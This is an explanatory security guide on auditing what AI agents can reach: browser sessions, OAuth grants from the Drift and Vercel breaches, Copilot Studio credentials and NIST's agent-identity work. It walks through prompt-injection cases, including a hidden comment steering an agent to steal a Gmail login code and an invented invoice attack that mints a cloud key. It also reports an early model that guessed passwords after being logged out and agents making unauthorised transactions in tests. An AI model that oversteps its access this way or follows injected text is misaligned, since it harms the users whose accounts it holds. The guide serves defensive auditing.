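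Anthropic's pages are also inconsistent about which sites are blocked. According to the safety page, adult and pirated content is blocked, and Claude asks before opening a financial site. According to a troubleshooting page, banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges are blocked by default. An organisation that wants to keep the agent away from its bank should therefore add the bank to its own blocklist.

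Both companies add confirmations for sensitive actions. OpenAI designed the cloud browser to ask before payments, bookings and other steps that are hard to reverse. Claude asks before it downloads a file or enters sensitive information, even on a site the user has set to always allow, and Anthropic prohibits it from making purchases or creating accounts.

*Administrator controls* can enforce some of these limits for a whole organisation. According to Anthropic, owners of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans can turn the extension off, restrict it to approved sites or block particular ones. Enterprise owners with custom roles can also decide which roles may use it. The extension is on by default for Team plans and most Enterprise plans, so an auditor may find it enabled where no administrator chose to enable it. The same site lists apply to the browser built into the Claude desktop app, which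 needs no extension and has its own switch. In OpenAI's products, workspace settings may affect which features a user sees, so the auditor should check those settings as well as the user's own lists of allowed and blocked sites.

### Prompt injection and what it can reach

A *prompt injection* is text in a web page, document or e-mail that an agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. It does more harm in a browser with many logins because the agent can carry information between sites. Browsers normally stop a script on one site from reading the user's mail on another, but an agent can open both sites, read the mail and type what it found into the first.

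OpenAI gives the example of a malicious comment that tells an agent to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to another website. The agent can get the code only if the browser has a logged-in Gmail session. With the code, the attacker may be able to take over an account that the user never opened in that browser.

In August 2025, Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that a hidden instruction in a Reddit comment could make Perplexity's Comet browser read a login code from the user's Gmail and post it as a reply. After Atlas launched, researchers manipulated its agent with a few words in a Google Doc, Fortune (2025) reported in December. OpenAI said at the time that such attacks would probably persist.

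The makers' newer tests show large improvements. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, Anthropic describes 129 simulated browser environments, none of which the models had seen in training. Professional attackers supplied the injections, and the designers made sure the agent always encountered them. The attacker had ten attempts in each environment, and a program checked whether the attack had worked. Anthropic ran each model without safeguards and then in auto mode, which adds one check on incoming content and another on outgoing actions. These are the results for models that reasoned before acting:

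| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

The 0.08% rate is one success in 1,290 attempts, and Anthropic's safety page gives the same figure as an upper limit for the extension. In a 2025 test that allowed 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic had measured 1.4% for its best model with safeguards. The two tests differ too much in design for an exact comparison.

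Even if the 129 environments were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% of environments (solving (1 − p)¹²⁹ = 0.05 for p). Real attackers will also try methods that the test did not include. But they rarely get ten attempts at a target they can study, and an agent often won't see the hostile text at all.

The settings matter more than the choice of model here. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 was almost as vulnerable as Opus 4.8, but no attack on it succeeded in auto mode. A user who skips approvals loses the check on outgoing actions. Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic used for the test, still checks incoming content, but Anthropic published no browser result for that check alone.

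OpenAI's published tests are less specific to browsers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an automated internal test, up from 96.23%. In an outside test of coding, tool use and computer use by the security company Gray Swan, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports 2.0% for Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test that used a different set of attacks, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0%. The figures for Astra and Opus 5 are not directly comparable because the attacks differed.

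An agent can also misuse a session without being attacked. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplace applications, including e-mail and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking records. Every task had a safe solution, but Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as disclosing data or making an unauthorised transaction, in 3.4% of runs. Instructions about when to ask for confirmation reduced this to 3.0%. In the relevant tests, they lowered unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3% but did not reduce data disclosure (4.3% without them, 4.5% with them). OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower. Still, restricting what the account can do is a stronger safeguard than a confirmation step that depends on the model noticing a problem.

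### Listing the sessions

The file sweep of a workstation misses most browser sessions, so the auditor has to look inside the browser, starting with its *profiles*. A profile is a separate set of cookies, passwords and extensions, and one person may have several.

| What to list | What to record | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Browser profiles | Each browser and profile the agent can open | Profiles from browsers no longer in use |
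| Cookies | Site, cookie name and expiry, never the value | Logins that a site keeps in other browser storage |
| Saved passwords | Site and account name | Passwords synchronised from another device |
| Extensions | Permissions and permanently allowed sites | A second agent |
| Session files | Location, site and date of creation | Copies on build servers |
| Hosted browsers | Provider and logged-in sites | Sessions that leave no trace on the user's machine |

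Most cookies are unrelated to logins, so the auditor notes the date of last activity for each important account, then opens the site and checks whether the browser is logged in. A cookie's expiry date shows when the browser will discard it, but the server can end the session earlier or renew it at each visit. Cookies without an expiry date normally disappear when the browser closes, unless the user has set the browser to restore the previous tabs.

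The auditor should check an extension's permissions in Chrome as well as in the product's own settings. The Codex extension may request Chrome permission to read and change data on all websites, although Codex then applies its own list of allowed sites. The extension may also request the browsing history from all the user's signed-in devices, which can contain internal addresses and search terms. Codex prompts the user before each use of that history.

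*Session files* hold cookies that automation tools such as Playwright can save after a developer logs in to test a website, so that later runs start logged in. Anyone who copies the file can usually use that login too. Such files often sit in a project folder, where a coding agent can read them, and sometimes in the repository. Secret scanners may miss them because session cookies have no common format.

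The audit inventory should also list retired browsers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* tells users not to assume that uninstalling Atlas deletes its data. Some users also exported their Atlas passwords to move them elsewhere. The exported file contains the passwords in readable form, so a coding agent on the same machine could read them.

Many services have a page of active sessions that shows each device, its approximate location and its last activity. The auditor matches the entries to the list from the browser:

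- An entry that matches a browser profile may cover both the user and an extension agent, because they share one session.
- An unfamiliar device may be a hosted browser, a copied session file or a thief.
- A cookie without an entry may have expired, or the service may not list every session.

If a service has no such page, the auditor can ask its administrator for the login records.

### Working out what a session allows

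Unlike a GitHub token, a session cookie usually has no scopes or permissions that an auditor can look up. The auditor should therefore record everything the account can do, except actions that require a fresh login the agent could not complete. The agent can complete a fresh login if the browser fills in a saved password, or if the service sends its code to a mailbox the agent can read.

Suppose an operations manager uses a browser agent to summarise the company's cloud costs each week and e-mail the result to a colleague. Her Chrome profile is logged in to her e-mail, the company's bank and the cloud provider's console, the website where administrators control its services. The register for this invented case would contain:

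| Field | E-mail | Bank | Cloud console |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 12 months, renewed at each visit | 10 minutes without activity | 12 hours |
| Can read | All mail, including login codes | Balances and statements | Bills, servers and databases |
| Can change | Send and delete mail | Pay existing recipients | Create and delete servers and databases |
| Can grant | Forward mail to another address | No | Create users and keys |
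| Fresh login | Password, to change the password | Approval on her phone, to add a recipient | Code by e-mail, to create a user or key |
| Decision | Replace | Remove | Replace |

The bank's phone approval limits the agent if the manager reads each request before she approves it. The agent can open the mailbox that receives the console's e-mailed code, so the code does not limit it and "Can grant" stays in the register. The auditor should also check whether Chrome has saved the e-mail password.

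An attacker could use all of this without breaking into any service. For example, a supplier's invoice could contain hidden instructions. The agent reads it while looking for last week's summary, opens the console and requests a new key. The console sends a code, which the agent reads and enters. The agent then emails the key to the attacker, who can keep using it after the manager logs out. The agent's safeguards might stop this at any step, and in Anthropic's tests they nearly always did. If they fail, each service receives a valid session and a correct code.

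The product's controls belong in a note beside the row. Claude's prohibition on financial transactions makes a payment less likely, but it doesn't change what the bank session allows. A different agent in the same profile would have different rules, and the manager can change the approval mode herself.

### Separate profiles and sign-out

This agent needs a separate browser profile with its own mailbox and a console user that can only read bills. It does not need access to the bank. With this setup, the same malicious invoice could still expose the cost figures and the agent's mail, but the agent could not create a key or delete a database.

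Anthropic likewise recommends a separate profile without access to banking, health or government accounts. The manager could easily undo this separation by signing in to the new profile with her usual Google account and turning on synchronisation, because Chrome can then copy in her saved passwords and extensions. Logging in to her usual accounts from the new profile would also give the agent the same powers it would have in her original one.

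The auditor then has to end the old sessions on the server, through the service's page of active sessions, before deleting the cookies and session files. Deleting a cookie removes only the browser's copy, and the server may still accept the same value from a session file or a thief. Ending the session first also lets the auditor check that the server has rejected it. If it has, the site will ask for a password even though the browser still has the old cookie. Once the cookie is deleted, the site would ask for a password whether or not the session had ended.

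The same applies to hosted browsers. OpenAI lets users clear the cloud browser's cookies for one site or for all, which signs that browser out. The auditor still checks the service's own list of active sessions to confirm that no other copy of the session works. If the service has no such list, changing the password often ends every session, but not always. Some sites issue tokens that their servers accept until they expire, so signing out may not take effect immediately. Signing out also does not revoke any permission the user granted through a "Sign in with" button.

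Saved passwords should be removed at the same time, since an agent that loses its session may try to log in again. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports that an early version of the model guessed passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service.

*Shorter sessions* limit the damage when nobody remembers to end one. A 30-day session is valid for 720 hours, but a weekly one-hour task needs only four or five of them. If the agent instead logs in each week for an eight-hour session, its sessions are valid for about 34 hours over the same 30 days. The user may have to complete each weekly login personally, so it makes sense to start with accounts that can move money, delete data or reset other passwords.

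### Device-bound sessions

A *device-bound session* makes a stolen cookie much less useful. At login, the browser creates a cryptographic key pair and gives the site the public key. The private key stays on the device, ideally in a security chip that does not release it. The site issues short-lived cookies, and the browser must sign a challenge with the private key to renew them. A thief who copies a cookie to another computer can use it only until it expires. The site has to support this method, so the auditor cannot assume that every login in a profile uses it.

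It would also stop most copied session files from working for long on other machines. That helps against theft, but a team that deliberately moves saved logins to a build server would need to give the server its own login.

Device binding does not prevent misuse by an agent in the same browser. When the agent opens the bank's site, the browser renews the cookie with the right key on the right device, as it does for the user. The entries in the operations manager's register for what the agent can read, change or grant would therefore stay the same.

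## Salesloft Drift: permissions users granted to an AI application

Logging out of a website doesn't cancel the permissions a user has granted to applications. The makers of those applications usually keep the tokens for these permissions on their own servers. In August 2025, a thief used tokens taken from Drift, an AI chat application owned by the sales software company Salesloft, to copy data from other companies' accounts.

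Companies put Drift on their websites to answer visitors' questions and pass likely buyers to sales staff. Many connected it to Salesforce, a service for storing customer records. The thief used Drift's tokens directly, so the theft did not depend on any error by the AI.

### From the consent screen to the refresh token

Suppose an employee wants an AI scheduling assistant to read her Google calendar. When she clicks "Connect", OAuth works as follows:

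1. The assistant's website sends her browser to Google with the application's public identifier, its *client ID*, and the scopes it wants.
2. Google shows her a consent screen with the application's name and those scopes.
3. She clicks "Allow". Google records the grant and sends her browser back with a one-time code.
4. The assistant's server sends Google the code and its *client secret*, a password that identifies the application.
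5. Google returns an *access token* and, if the application asked for one, a *refresh token*.

The assistant attaches the access token to each request for calendar data. After about an hour the token expires, and the assistant uses the refresh token and client secret to get another. The employee doesn't have to approve the renewal or be online. An assistant that renews its token every hour would receive 8,760 access tokens a year from the employee's original approval.

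The grant can outlast the task because this exchange contains no information about when the task ends. If the employee used the product for one meeting and then lost interest, its server may keep reading her calendar. Google cancels refresh tokens left unused for six months, but an application that synchronises in the background never reaches that limit.

A password change may not help either, since the application never had the password. Google cancels a refresh token that includes Gmail scopes when the user changes her password, but a token that covers only her calendar keeps working. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* (2026), an opinion article, is therefore too general when it describes stolen OAuth tokens as surviving password resets and never expiring. An auditor should revoke the grant itself rather than rely on a password change.

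### The theft of Drift's tokens

The theft began with Salesloft's GitHub account. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, Google's security firm Mandiant found that the intruder had used Salesloft's personal access tokens to look for secrets and had copied code and environment variables. The intruder later entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

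| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Earliest activity that Mandiant found |
| 8–18 August | The thief copies data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | The thief reads e-mail in some Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 28 August | Google confirms the e-mail theft; Salesforce disables Drift, then all Salesloft integrations |
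| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesforce restores the other Salesloft integrations, but not Drift |
| 16 September | Drift comes back online |

According to Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thief first counted each company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported them. One query selected users' names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers, and another selected up to 10,000 support cases at once. Support cases are valuable because people paste passwords and keys into them when they ask for help. The thief searched the copied data for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. To hide the theft, the thief deleted the query jobs, but Salesforce's logs remained intact.

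The data taken varied between companies. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) lists mostly business contacts, internal sales records and basic support cases.

The commonly cited figure of over 700 organisations comes from The Hacker News (2025), which quotes Google's threat intelligence group as saying it knew of that many "potentially impacted" organisations. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) refers to "a small number" of customers. Neither Google nor Salesforce published a count of confirmed thefts, so the figure is best read as the number of organisations that had reason to investigate.

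Google confirmed theft from two connected services, Salesforce and Google Workspace, and in Workspace it involved only "a very small number" of accounts. Salesforce disconnected Drift from Slack and from its marketing product Pardot as a precaution. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and Google revoked those for Drift Email. Salesloft also replaced the client keys that it managed centrally, and reports that this invalidated all affected OAuth tokens. Replacing the keys works because a thief normally needs the application's current secret to use a refresh token. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves at each service.

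Revocation came two days after the last recorded Salesforce theft, too late to protect the copied data. Larsen and colleagues told customers to search their Salesforce records for exposed secrets and replace any they found.

According to Sophos (2025), its subsidiary Secureworks had shut down Drift and all its integrations in April, four months before the theft. Sophos still used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce. The lack of a connection protected both companies, and an audit that removed an unneeded connection would have protected other customers in the same way.

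### Vercel and the "Allow All" grant

In April 2026, an attacker got into the systems of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, partly through permissions granted to an AI tool. Vercel (2026) confirms that the incident began with a compromise of Context.ai, a third-party tool that a Vercel employee used.

Context AI launched an "AI Office Suite" in June 2025. Its agents wrote documents and presentations, and users could let them act in other applications. Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) states that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context AI customer, so an auditor who looked only at Vercel's list of suppliers would have missed the grant.

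The attacker stole tokens from Context AI's servers and used one to get into a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account. From there, the attacker reached the employee's Vercel account and then an internal Vercel environment, where they decrypted customers' environment variables. The stolen variables did not have Vercel's "sensitive" setting, which prevents anyone from reading a variable's value later.

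Vercel does not explain how the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel account. Help Net Security describes a common method, using the victim's mailbox to reset a password or receive a sign-in link.

Context AI had discovered the intrusion in March and shut down the affected servers along with the consumer product. It realised only in April, after hearing from Vercel, that the attacker had probably taken OAuth tokens too. Shutting down an application's servers does not cancel the permissions users granted it through Google, so stolen tokens may keep working. An auditor should therefore look for permissions granted to products that no longer exist.

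Vercel attributes the incident to Context AI's compromise, while Context AI points out that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed such a broad grant. These explanations are compatible, since Context AI was responsible for protecting the tokens and Vercel could have required administrator approval before any employee created one.

### Changes to approval rules

Microsoft has tightened its defaults the most. In June 2025, before the Drift theft, it announced that users would no longer be able to approve third-party access to files and sites by default, although they could ask an administrator to do so. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions* (2025) reports that Microsoft blocked four permissions in that first change, in August, and 20 more, for mail, calendars and Teams, by late November. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent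 policy will block 8 additional permissions* (2026) brings the total to 32. The changes apply only to organisations that use Microsoft's own policy. Microsoft (2026) says in its notice of the latest change that existing consents remain valid.

In September 2025, Salesforce began blocking most users from connecting applications that an administrator had not installed. Salesforce Ben dates the announcement to 18 August, two days before Salesloft disclosed the problem, so the change was not a response to Drift. The restriction would not have stopped the theft, because customers had installed Drift themselves. According to Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025), many users can also keep using applications they had already authorised. An administrator can install such an application to bring it under the company's policies, but according to Limio (2025),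 which makes one of these applications, installing it does not revoke its current tokens.

Google's changes leave more to the user. For some web apps and add-ons, Google (2025) introduced a consent screen that lets users approve scopes individually, and Google (2026) extended it to more Chat apps in January. The screen helps only if the user refuses something, and the Vercel employee had allowed everything. Harshawat explains in *Restrict App Access in Google Workspace* that, by default, users can give any third-party application access to their data. Administrators can restrict this, and since August 2025 users whose requests are blocked have been able to ask for approval, according to Google's *Approval workflow for enterprise users to request access to unconfigured apps* (2025).

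On Microsoft's and Salesforce's platforms, an organisation with strict rules today may still have grants that its users made under looser rules. The auditor has to review those grants separately.

### Working out what a grant can reach

As with a GitHub token, the effective permissions of an OAuth token that acts for one user are the overlap of its scopes, S, and the user's own rights, U:

E = S ∩ U

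Suppose a company has 50,000 files. One employee can open 1,200 of them and edit 300, while an administrator can open and edit all 50,000.

| Whose token | Scope | Files it can read | Files it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Calendar only | 0 | 0 |
| Employee | Read files | 1,200 | 0 |
| Employee | Read and edit files | 1,200 | 300 |
| Administrator | Read files | 50,000 | 0 |

The employee's rights can change after she clicks "Allow". If she joins a project with 3,000 files she could not open before, her token's read access grows from 1,200 files to 4,200, and she sees no new consent screen. A thief who steals tokens from the vendor can also combine users' access. If a colleague's token gives access to 900 files, 500 of which the employee can also open before she joins the project, the two tokens together give access to 1,200 + 900 − 500 = 1,600 files.

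Larsen and colleagues report that the e-mail tokens stolen in the Drift breach gave access only to the Google accounts that users had connected to Drift, not to their colleagues' mailboxes. A Salesforce integration, however, often works through a single account with access to most customer records, so one token can expose much of the company's data. An agent that serves many people through a connection its maker set up can do the same.

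An *application-wide grant* is not limited to one user's access. Microsoft calls these grants application permissions. Google's equivalent, domain-wide delegation, lets an application act as any user in the organisation within the scopes an administrator has approved.

Suppose a company has 400 mailboxes with an average of 8,000 messages each. A token limited to one employee's mail gives access to about 8,000 messages. An application-wide grant to read mail gives access to all 3.2 million, including the mail of people who have never used the application. If an administrator restricts the grant to the support team's 15 mailboxes, it gives access to about 120,000.

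In Microsoft's identity service, Entra, an auditor can easily confuse an application permission with a delegated permission that an administrator has consented to for the whole organisation. With the delegated permission, users don't see a consent screen, but the application still needs a user to sign in and gets only that user's access. The permission's type, "delegated" or "application", shows whether these limits apply.

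### Listing grants as an administrator

Asking employees which applications they have connected would miss the ones they have forgotten, so the auditor starts from each service's administration pages:

| What to record | Google Workspace | Microsoft Entra | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | App list under Security > Access and data control > API controls | Enterprise applications | Connected Apps OAuth Usage, in Setup |
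| Users | Number in the app list; names in the OAuth log | User consents on the application's permissions page | Names behind the user count |
| Scopes | Application's details | Permissions page | Application's settings |
| Last use | OAuth log | Sign-in logs | Date beside each user |
| Publisher | Verification status and client ID | Verified publisher, if any | Package publisher or developer's contact details |

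Google lists domain-wide delegation on a separate page under API controls, so an auditor who exports only the app list will miss the most powerful grants. In Entra, the auditor should include the non-interactive sign-in logs, because an application's background token renewals do not appear in the interactive logs. Entra keeps sign-in logs for at most 30 days unless the customer stores them elsewhere.

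An application's name is weak evidence of who made it. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) describes criminals who persuaded Salesforce users to authorise a malicious version of Data Loader, a genuine Salesforce tool. The client ID is more reliable, and Vercel published the client ID of Context AI's application so that other companies could look for it. BeyondMachines' *Vercel Discloses Internal System Breach Following Third-Party OAuth Compromise* (2026) recommends that administrators filter Google's app list by that ID.

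The auditor should save a copy of each list. In August 2026, some Salesforce customers could not load the "Manage Connected Apps" page for almost six days, according to the company's status notices. If data had been stolen during that time, a saved list would at least have shown them which applications to ask about.

For each grant, the register lists the vendor under "Storage" but someone in the customer's own organisation under "Owner". If an employee connects her work mailbox to an AI product on trial, the entry should show that the product reads production data.

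### Revoking a grant and testing the result

Before revoking a grant, the auditor records its users and scopes and makes the same checks as for a leftover key. Removing the application from a phone or closing the account with the vendor may leave the grant in place, so the administrator has to revoke it at the service that issued the tokens.

| Service | Cancel existing access | Prevent new approvals |
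|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | Remove the application from each user's connected applications | Block it under API controls |
| Microsoft Entra | Delete its permission grants and revoke the affected users' refresh tokens | Disable sign-in to the application |
| Salesforce | Revoke it on the OAuth usage page | Block it on the same page |

The second step matters because a user who sees an error may click "Connect" again. For an application-wide grant, the administrator also has to remove the domain-wide delegation at Google or the application permission in Entra. Revoking users' refresh tokens would not affect this grant, because the application can request access without a user's involvement.

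An access token issued just before the revocation may keep working until it expires. Entra access tokens usually last 60 to 90 minutes, so a successful request ten minutes after the revocation does not prove that the refresh token is still valid. In Salesforce, the access token's lifetime depends on the customer's session settings, and Larsen and colleagues advise customers to shorten it.

If the organisation runs the application itself, the auditor can test the refresh token by sending it to the service with the application's current client secret. The service should return the error `invalid_grant`. The error `invalid_client` means only that the service rejected the application's credentials, so it doesn't show whether the refresh token still works. If the request succeeds, the refresh token still works, and the auditor should discard the new access token without printing it.

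With an outside vendor, only the vendor has the refresh token, so the auditor needs indirect evidence. The auditor waits until any access token must have expired, then asks the application to do something harmless, such as read a test calendar entry. The application must try to fetch the entry afresh, not show a saved copy, and should report that it has lost its connection. The auditor then checks that the service's logs contain no later successful requests from that client ID, and checks again a week later in case a user has reconnected the application.

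### What the customer cannot see

None of these pages shows how a vendor stores its tokens, so the customer can't see whether the vendor encrypts them, how many of its employees can read them or whether a copy remains in a backup. After the Drift theft, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into Drift's AWS environment or why the company kept OAuth tokens there. Mandiant's later summary lists improvements to Drift's security but doesn't cover either point.

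Many AI products need to store tokens centrally. Arcade, which sells a competing approach, explains that an agent platform keeps refresh tokens on its servers so that agents can work while the user is away. The platform also tends to request broad scopes because it doesn't know in advance which tools a user will need. One break-in can therefore affect many customers. Material Security (2026) reports that in May 2026 attackers took about 5,001 GitHub OAuth tokens and 5,241 API keys from Composio, which connects agents to other services. The attack started with a stolen token for an employee's Gmail.

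A customer can ask the vendor how it stores tokens and read its security reports, but has to rely on the answers. The customer has more control over what someone could do with a stolen token. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) recommends granting only the scopes an integration needs, giving each integration its own identity and disabling unused ones. It also recommends tokens that work only for a sender who holds a particular cryptographic key, where the service supports them.

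Some services can also restrict the network addresses from which a token can be used. Salesloft published Drift's addresses and advised customers to treat successful connections from any others as suspect. The thief's known addresses included those of rented cloud servers and Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Customers could have blocked requests from those addresses by setting Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from Drift's addresses. This restriction would not have stopped an intruder who sent requests from inside Drift's systems.

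## Microsoft and NIST: whose account an agent should use

Drift and Context AI's agents used permissions that individual users had granted. A company that builds its own agent has to decide whether the agent will use its builder's account, the requesting user's account or an account of its own. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code tool for building agents, part of this decision is a setting that the agent's builder usually chooses.

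### Maker and user credentials

Microsoft calls the person who builds an agent its *maker*. When the maker adds a tool that needs a login, such as a connection to a database, the agent can either use the maker's stored credentials or ask each user to sign in. Both options are available by default. Microsoft warns that if the agent uses the maker's credentials, users may see data or take actions that only the maker's account permits. It recommends using the maker's credentials for low-risk lookups, such as finding the support team's phone number for a postal code.

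Suppose a finance manager builds an agent that answers questions about pay. She connects it to the payroll system, where she can read and correct the records of all 400 employees, and shares it with the whole company. A junior employee then tries it:

| Event | Maker's credentials | User's credentials |
|---|---|---|
| He asks for his own payslip | The agent shows it | The agent shows it after he signs in |
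| He asks what his colleagues earn | The agent can show all 400 salaries | The payroll system refuses |
| He asks for a correction to his salary | The payroll system accepts it, if the agent has a tool for corrections | The payroll system refuses |
| An auditor reads the payroll system's log | It names the manager | It names the junior employee |
| The agent has to send a report at 3 a.m. | It can | It fails, because nobody is there to sign in |

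If the agent uses the manager's credentials, the payroll system can't distinguish a junior employee's request from the manager's. The manager could instruct the agent to show people only their own pay, but then the model would have to enforce the rule, and a misleading question might get past it. Sharing the agent with fewer people reduces the number who could exploit this, but each would still have the manager's access.

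Running the agent with the user's credentials prevents this problem but doesn't correct permissions that are already too broad. If the junior employee's account can open a forgotten salary spreadsheet, an agent with a search tool may find it for him.

### What an administrator can list and restrict

An administrator can allow makers to use only their own credentials, only the users' credentials, or both. The setting applies to one Power Platform environment or a group of them. These environments are Microsoft's containers for agents and apps, and may not match a company's development, staging and production environments. According to a Microsoft notice reposted by itelio, the option to block makers' credentials became generally available on 25 August 2026 and is off by default.

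Blocking them affects existing agents immediately. Users have to sign in when they start a new conversation, and agents that run on a schedule fail. The block also covers stored API keys and automated workflows that an agent uses as tools. The administrator should therefore list the scheduled agents first and give them another way to log in.

An auditor can find tools that use a maker's login by running Maester's open-source check, *AI agents should not use author (maker) authentication for connections*. Microsoft's administration pages list the connectors an agent can call. The `Operations.Execute.All` permission lets the agent use everything a connector offers, while narrower permissions name single operations. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* explains that this list leaves out custom connectors and MCP servers. The list also shows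 access to the connector, not to the data behind it, so the auditor still has to find out what the manager's payroll account can do.

### How Microsoft Entra Agent ID works

Microsoft now also gives agents their own identities through Entra Agent ID, the part of its identity service designed for agents. Microsoft says Entra Agent ID is generally available. An *agent identity* is a kind of service role that Entra labels as an agent.

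Developers create agent identities from a template called a *blueprint*. Compass Security (2026) points out that the blueprint holds the credentials while each agent identity holds its own permissions, so anyone who steals a blueprint's credentials may be able to act as every agent made from it. For Copilot Studio agents, Microsoft keeps the blueprint, and nobody in the customer's organisation can create tokens for these agents.

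#### Sponsors and owners

Every new agent identity needs a *sponsor*, the person or group who decides whether the company still needs the agent. It can also have *owners*, who manage its technical settings. According to Microsoft, a sponsor can disable or delete an agent, and an owner can undo the deletion. If a sponsor leaves the company, Entra passes the role to the sponsor's manager.

The sponsor is a good starting point for the register's "Owner" field, but the auditor should confirm that the sponsor knows what the agent does, especially if the role passed to them automatically. Some older agents have no sponsor.

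#### Permissions

An agent identity can receive roles in Entra, roles for particular cloud resources, delegated permissions and application permissions. Microsoft blocks the most powerful of these, such as the Global Administrator role and full control of all user accounts. The remaining roles can still be broad. Microsoft's list of permitted roles in June 2026 included Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which manage a company's mail and document systems.

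Agents can also inherit permissions from their blueprint. Suppose a company has made 20 agents from one blueprint, and one of them needs to read calendars. If an administrator grants this permission to the blueprint and the blueprint passes it on, all 20 agents receive it, and so does any agent made from it later. Microsoft notes that inherited permissions appear only in the tokens the agent receives, not on the agent's page in the admin center or in Microsoft's API.

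An auditor who copies only the agent's page into the register could therefore miss much of what the agent can do. The auditor should also read the blueprint's permissions and check a fresh token, where the `scp` field lists delegated permissions and the `roles` field lists application permissions.

Auditors should check the administrators of agents too. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the role for managing agents, Agent ID Administrator, also let its holder take ownership of software identities unrelated to agents. Microsoft fixed this on 9 April. An auditor should look for any unexplained owners added before then.

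#### Retirement

An administrator can disable a single agent, a blueprint and all its agents, or every agent identity in the organisation. Microsoft warns that the last option can lead teams to return to less visible kinds of identity. Deleting an agent in Copilot Studio also removes its identity from Entra.

Some agents also have a user account, for example to receive mail. Microsoft says that deleting the agent's identity leaves this account in place, unable to log in, until an administrator removes it by hand. Disabling the user account but leaving the identity active is more dangerous, because the agent looks retired once its mailbox is closed but can still obtain tokens. Rencore, which sells software for managing Microsoft services, checks for agents in this state.

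Microsoft is also previewing a policy for inactive agents. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, it notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. An agent that runs only at the end of the financial year would be disabled every year, so its owner should exempt it or plan to reactivate it.

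#### Agents with two identities

An agent with its own identity can still use somebody else's. Microsoft began moving older Copilot Studio agents to Entra Agent ID automatically in September 2026, but agents outside Microsoft Teams still call their connectors through the earlier login system. The payroll agent could therefore have an Entra identity with a sponsor and few permissions while it reads salaries through the finance manager's account, so the register needs separate rows for the identity and the account.

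### What NIST has asked and proposed

Microsoft's system covers its own identity service and the services connected to it. NIST is working on guidance that would apply to products from many suppliers. In their concept paper of February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. Besides the question of minimal privileges, they asked:

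- *Identification:* What information should an agent's identity contain? Should the identity be permanent or last for one task?
- *Authorization:* Should an agent's permissions change when it gains a new tool? If it combines data from several sources, who may see the result?
- *Delegation:* How can an agent prove that it acts for a particular person, and how can a system connect a person's approval to the action?
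- *Logging:* How can a company keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed and that lead back to a person's authorization?

The paper lists standards that might help to answer them:

| Standard | Possible use for agents |
|---|---|
| MCP | Connecting an agent to tools and data |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issuing tokens with limited access |
| OpenID Connect | Confirming who the user is |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Giving running software a cryptographic identity |
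| SCIM | Creating, updating and removing accounts across services |
| Next Generation Access Control | Deciding access from attributes of users and data |

The concept paper drew more than 600 responses. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* used them to describe common mistakes, including sharing a person's passwords with an agent and running an agent under a local user's account. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it.

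In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises them: each agent should have a distinct identity that can be traced to whoever launched it, its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully meet all ten.

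The project is still at an early stage. Galluzzo (2026) called it "planned" in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the programme entry for a conference session on 10 November. The project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives its status as "Soliciting Comments". (US agencies now write "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".) NIST intends to publish a practice guide with worked examples, but companies have to choose identities for their agents before it appears.

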